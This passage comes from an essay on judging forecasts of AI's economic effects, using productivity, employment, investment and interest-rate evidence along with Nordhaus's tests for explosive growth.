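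Optimists and pessimists start from similar numbers for single tasks. Acemoglu assumed a 27% saving in labour costs, and the OECD assumed 30% in its more optimistic forecast. One study available to them found that an AI assistant raised employees' productivity by 14% in the first month and about 25% after three months. More such studies would do little to settle the dispute unless they covered harder work, where Acemoglu expects smaller gains.

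Whole firms have seen much less. Nine in ten of the executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, which is about 0.47 points a year and close to Cowen's guess. This is consistent with their forecasts that output would rise by 0.8% and employment would fall by 0.7%. Yotzov and colleagues can score these forecasts in 2029 by asking the same firms again, although executives may find it hard to separate AI's effect from everything else that changed.

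Investment has grown faster than an early optimistic forecast suggested. In 2023 Goldman Sachs's economists thought that American investment in AI might approach 1% of output by 2030. The $448 billion that the five companies spent in 2025 was already about 1.5% of American output, though not all of it went on AI or was spent in America, so the comparison isn't exact. High spending reflects what companies expect, which may be wrong. Because building a data centre adds to output whether or not anyone uses it, investment can lift growth for several years before AI makes anyone more productive.

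The employment figures support the forecasters who expected little disruption by now. In the Census survey of November 2025 to February 2026, 2.3% of firms said AI had increased their employment over the previous six months, 2.0% said it had reduced it and 95.7% reported no change. The answers were almost the same two years earlier. The survey counts firms, not workers, but Tabarrok notes that large and small firms gave similar answers.

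An average can hide losses in particular groups. Karger and colleagues cite a study that found a 13% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. A Danish study found a similar fall but no strong link to whether the employer had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. That claim is still unresolved and has no probability attached. The economists' median forecast for unemployment in 2030 was 5%.

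The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports that output per hour grew 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026. It grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in that quarter alone, but one quarter is too noisy to use. If growth would have been 1.5% without AI, Acemoglu's forecast implies 1.57% and a gain of 1.5 points implies 3%. If s is 1.5, the observed 2.1% favours Acemoglu's forecast by only 1.1 to 1. Goldman Sachs could also argue that the ten years covered by its forecast hadn't started yet.

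### When a delay becomes an excuse

If the productivity gains predicted from AI haven't appeared, the forecaster may be right that they need more time. Electricity took about 30 years to raise productivity, because owners first had to rebuild their factories around it. New technology can also lower measured productivity for a while. If a firm moves 5 of its 100 workers from serving customers to reorganising the business around AI, it sells less per worker that year. The reorganisation is an investment, but official statistics omit much of it.

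The argument that slow adoption delays AI's effect on growth becomes an excuse when the delay has no limit. An optimist can then explain away each year of ordinary growth as a lag, and a sceptic can forecast low growth whatever AI can do, on the grounds that adoption is always slow.

Forecasters can fix this by stating the lag in advance. Goldman Sachs suggested that AI might start to boost American output in 2027, which is useful, though "might" should be replaced with a probability. Forecasters could also tie the forecast to adoption. Goldman Sachs's economists had observed that productivity booms tend to begin once about half of businesses have adopted a technology, so a forecaster could predict a boom within five years of that point.

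The forecaster would still have to name the survey, because AI has already passed the halfway mark in the survey of executives, at 69%, but not in the Census Bureau's.

The other common defence is that some output goes unmeasured. Statisticians value most things at their price, so measured output can fall when a free chatbot replaces a $100 consultation, even though the customer is better off. Growth figures could therefore understate AI's benefits.

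Surveys can help estimate how much larger. American output is about $30 trillion a year, so hiding one percentage point of growth would take $300 billion in unmeasured benefits, or about $1,100 for each of the roughly 270 million Americans aged 16 and over. If this happened every year for ten years, the hidden benefit would reach about $11,000 per person a year. Researchers can ask people how much money they would accept to give up AI for a month, and answers far below a twelfth of that would count against the claim. Unmeasured benefits could plausibly hide Cowen's half a percentage point of growth for a few years, but they could not plausibly hide 30% growth.

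This defence doesn't change the score of a forecast about official output. A forecaster who cares about unmeasured benefits should forecast them separately.

### What interest rates can reveal

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed using financial markets instead of waiting for growth. Their argument starts from a standard formula for the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation:

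interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth in consumption,

where γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so lenders have to offer them more. With impatience of 1% and γ of 1, expected growth of 2% gives a rate of 3%, and expected growth of 10% gives 11%. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save, and a 2% yearly risk of extinction would add about 2 points. Both hopes and fears about transformative AI should therefore raise long-term rates. The three economists took the low rates of the early 2020s as evidence that investors expected neither outcome soon.

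The test is weaker when investors are unsure. Suppose they see a 20% chance that consumption will grow by 10% a year for 30 years, and an 80% chance that it will grow by the usual 2%. The 30-year rate then rises only from 3% to about 3.7%, less than the 4.6% that the average expected growth of 3.6% might suggest. This is because a bond is worth most to people in the futures where they are poor, so the slow-growth futures largely determine its price. Government borrowing or a change in central bank policy could easily hide a difference of that size. So could a rush by AI companies to borrow for data centres, which would raise rates even if the data centres turned out to be useless.

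Workers who expect to lose their jobs to AI may also save more, which lowers interest rates. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the median economist expected workers' share of national income to fall from about 55% to 45% by 2050 if AI progress was rapid.

Investors could also be wrong. Someone who is sure that markets underestimate AI can bet against long-term bonds, but the bet pays off only when other investors change their minds, and no one could collect if humanity went extinct. Comparing a forecast with interest rates is like reciprocal scoring in that it tests the forecast against other people's beliefs. Low rates therefore can't settle who is right, though they give someone who expects explosive growth a reason to ask what investors have missed.

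### Nordhaus's signs of acceleration

In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus looked in the economic record for early signs of explosive growth. If computers can easily replace workers, falling computing prices should make productivity grow faster each decade, make capital grow faster than output, and raise the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Most of the signs he looked for were missing, and he concluded that explosive growth was not near.

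Two of the signs look more favourable now. Productivity has grown faster since 2019, although chance could explain the increase. The Tribune also reports that labour's share of output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. That leaves a larger share for the owners of capital, as Nordhaus's test requires, but weaker unions or less competition between companies could have the same effect. The economists in the survey forecast a labour share of 54.3% for 2030. Scoring that forecast as an early miss would be a mistake, because their starting figure of 55.5% for 2025 probably comes from a different series.

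The main objection to Nordhaus's tests is that they may give little warning. Suppose the share of tasks that AI performs starts at 1% and doubles every two years. After six years it is 8%, and the tests would probably show nothing unusual, because the effect on growth could still be too small to distinguish from the usual variation. Four years later it is 32%, roughly the level at which growth in the GATE model can exceed 20% a year.
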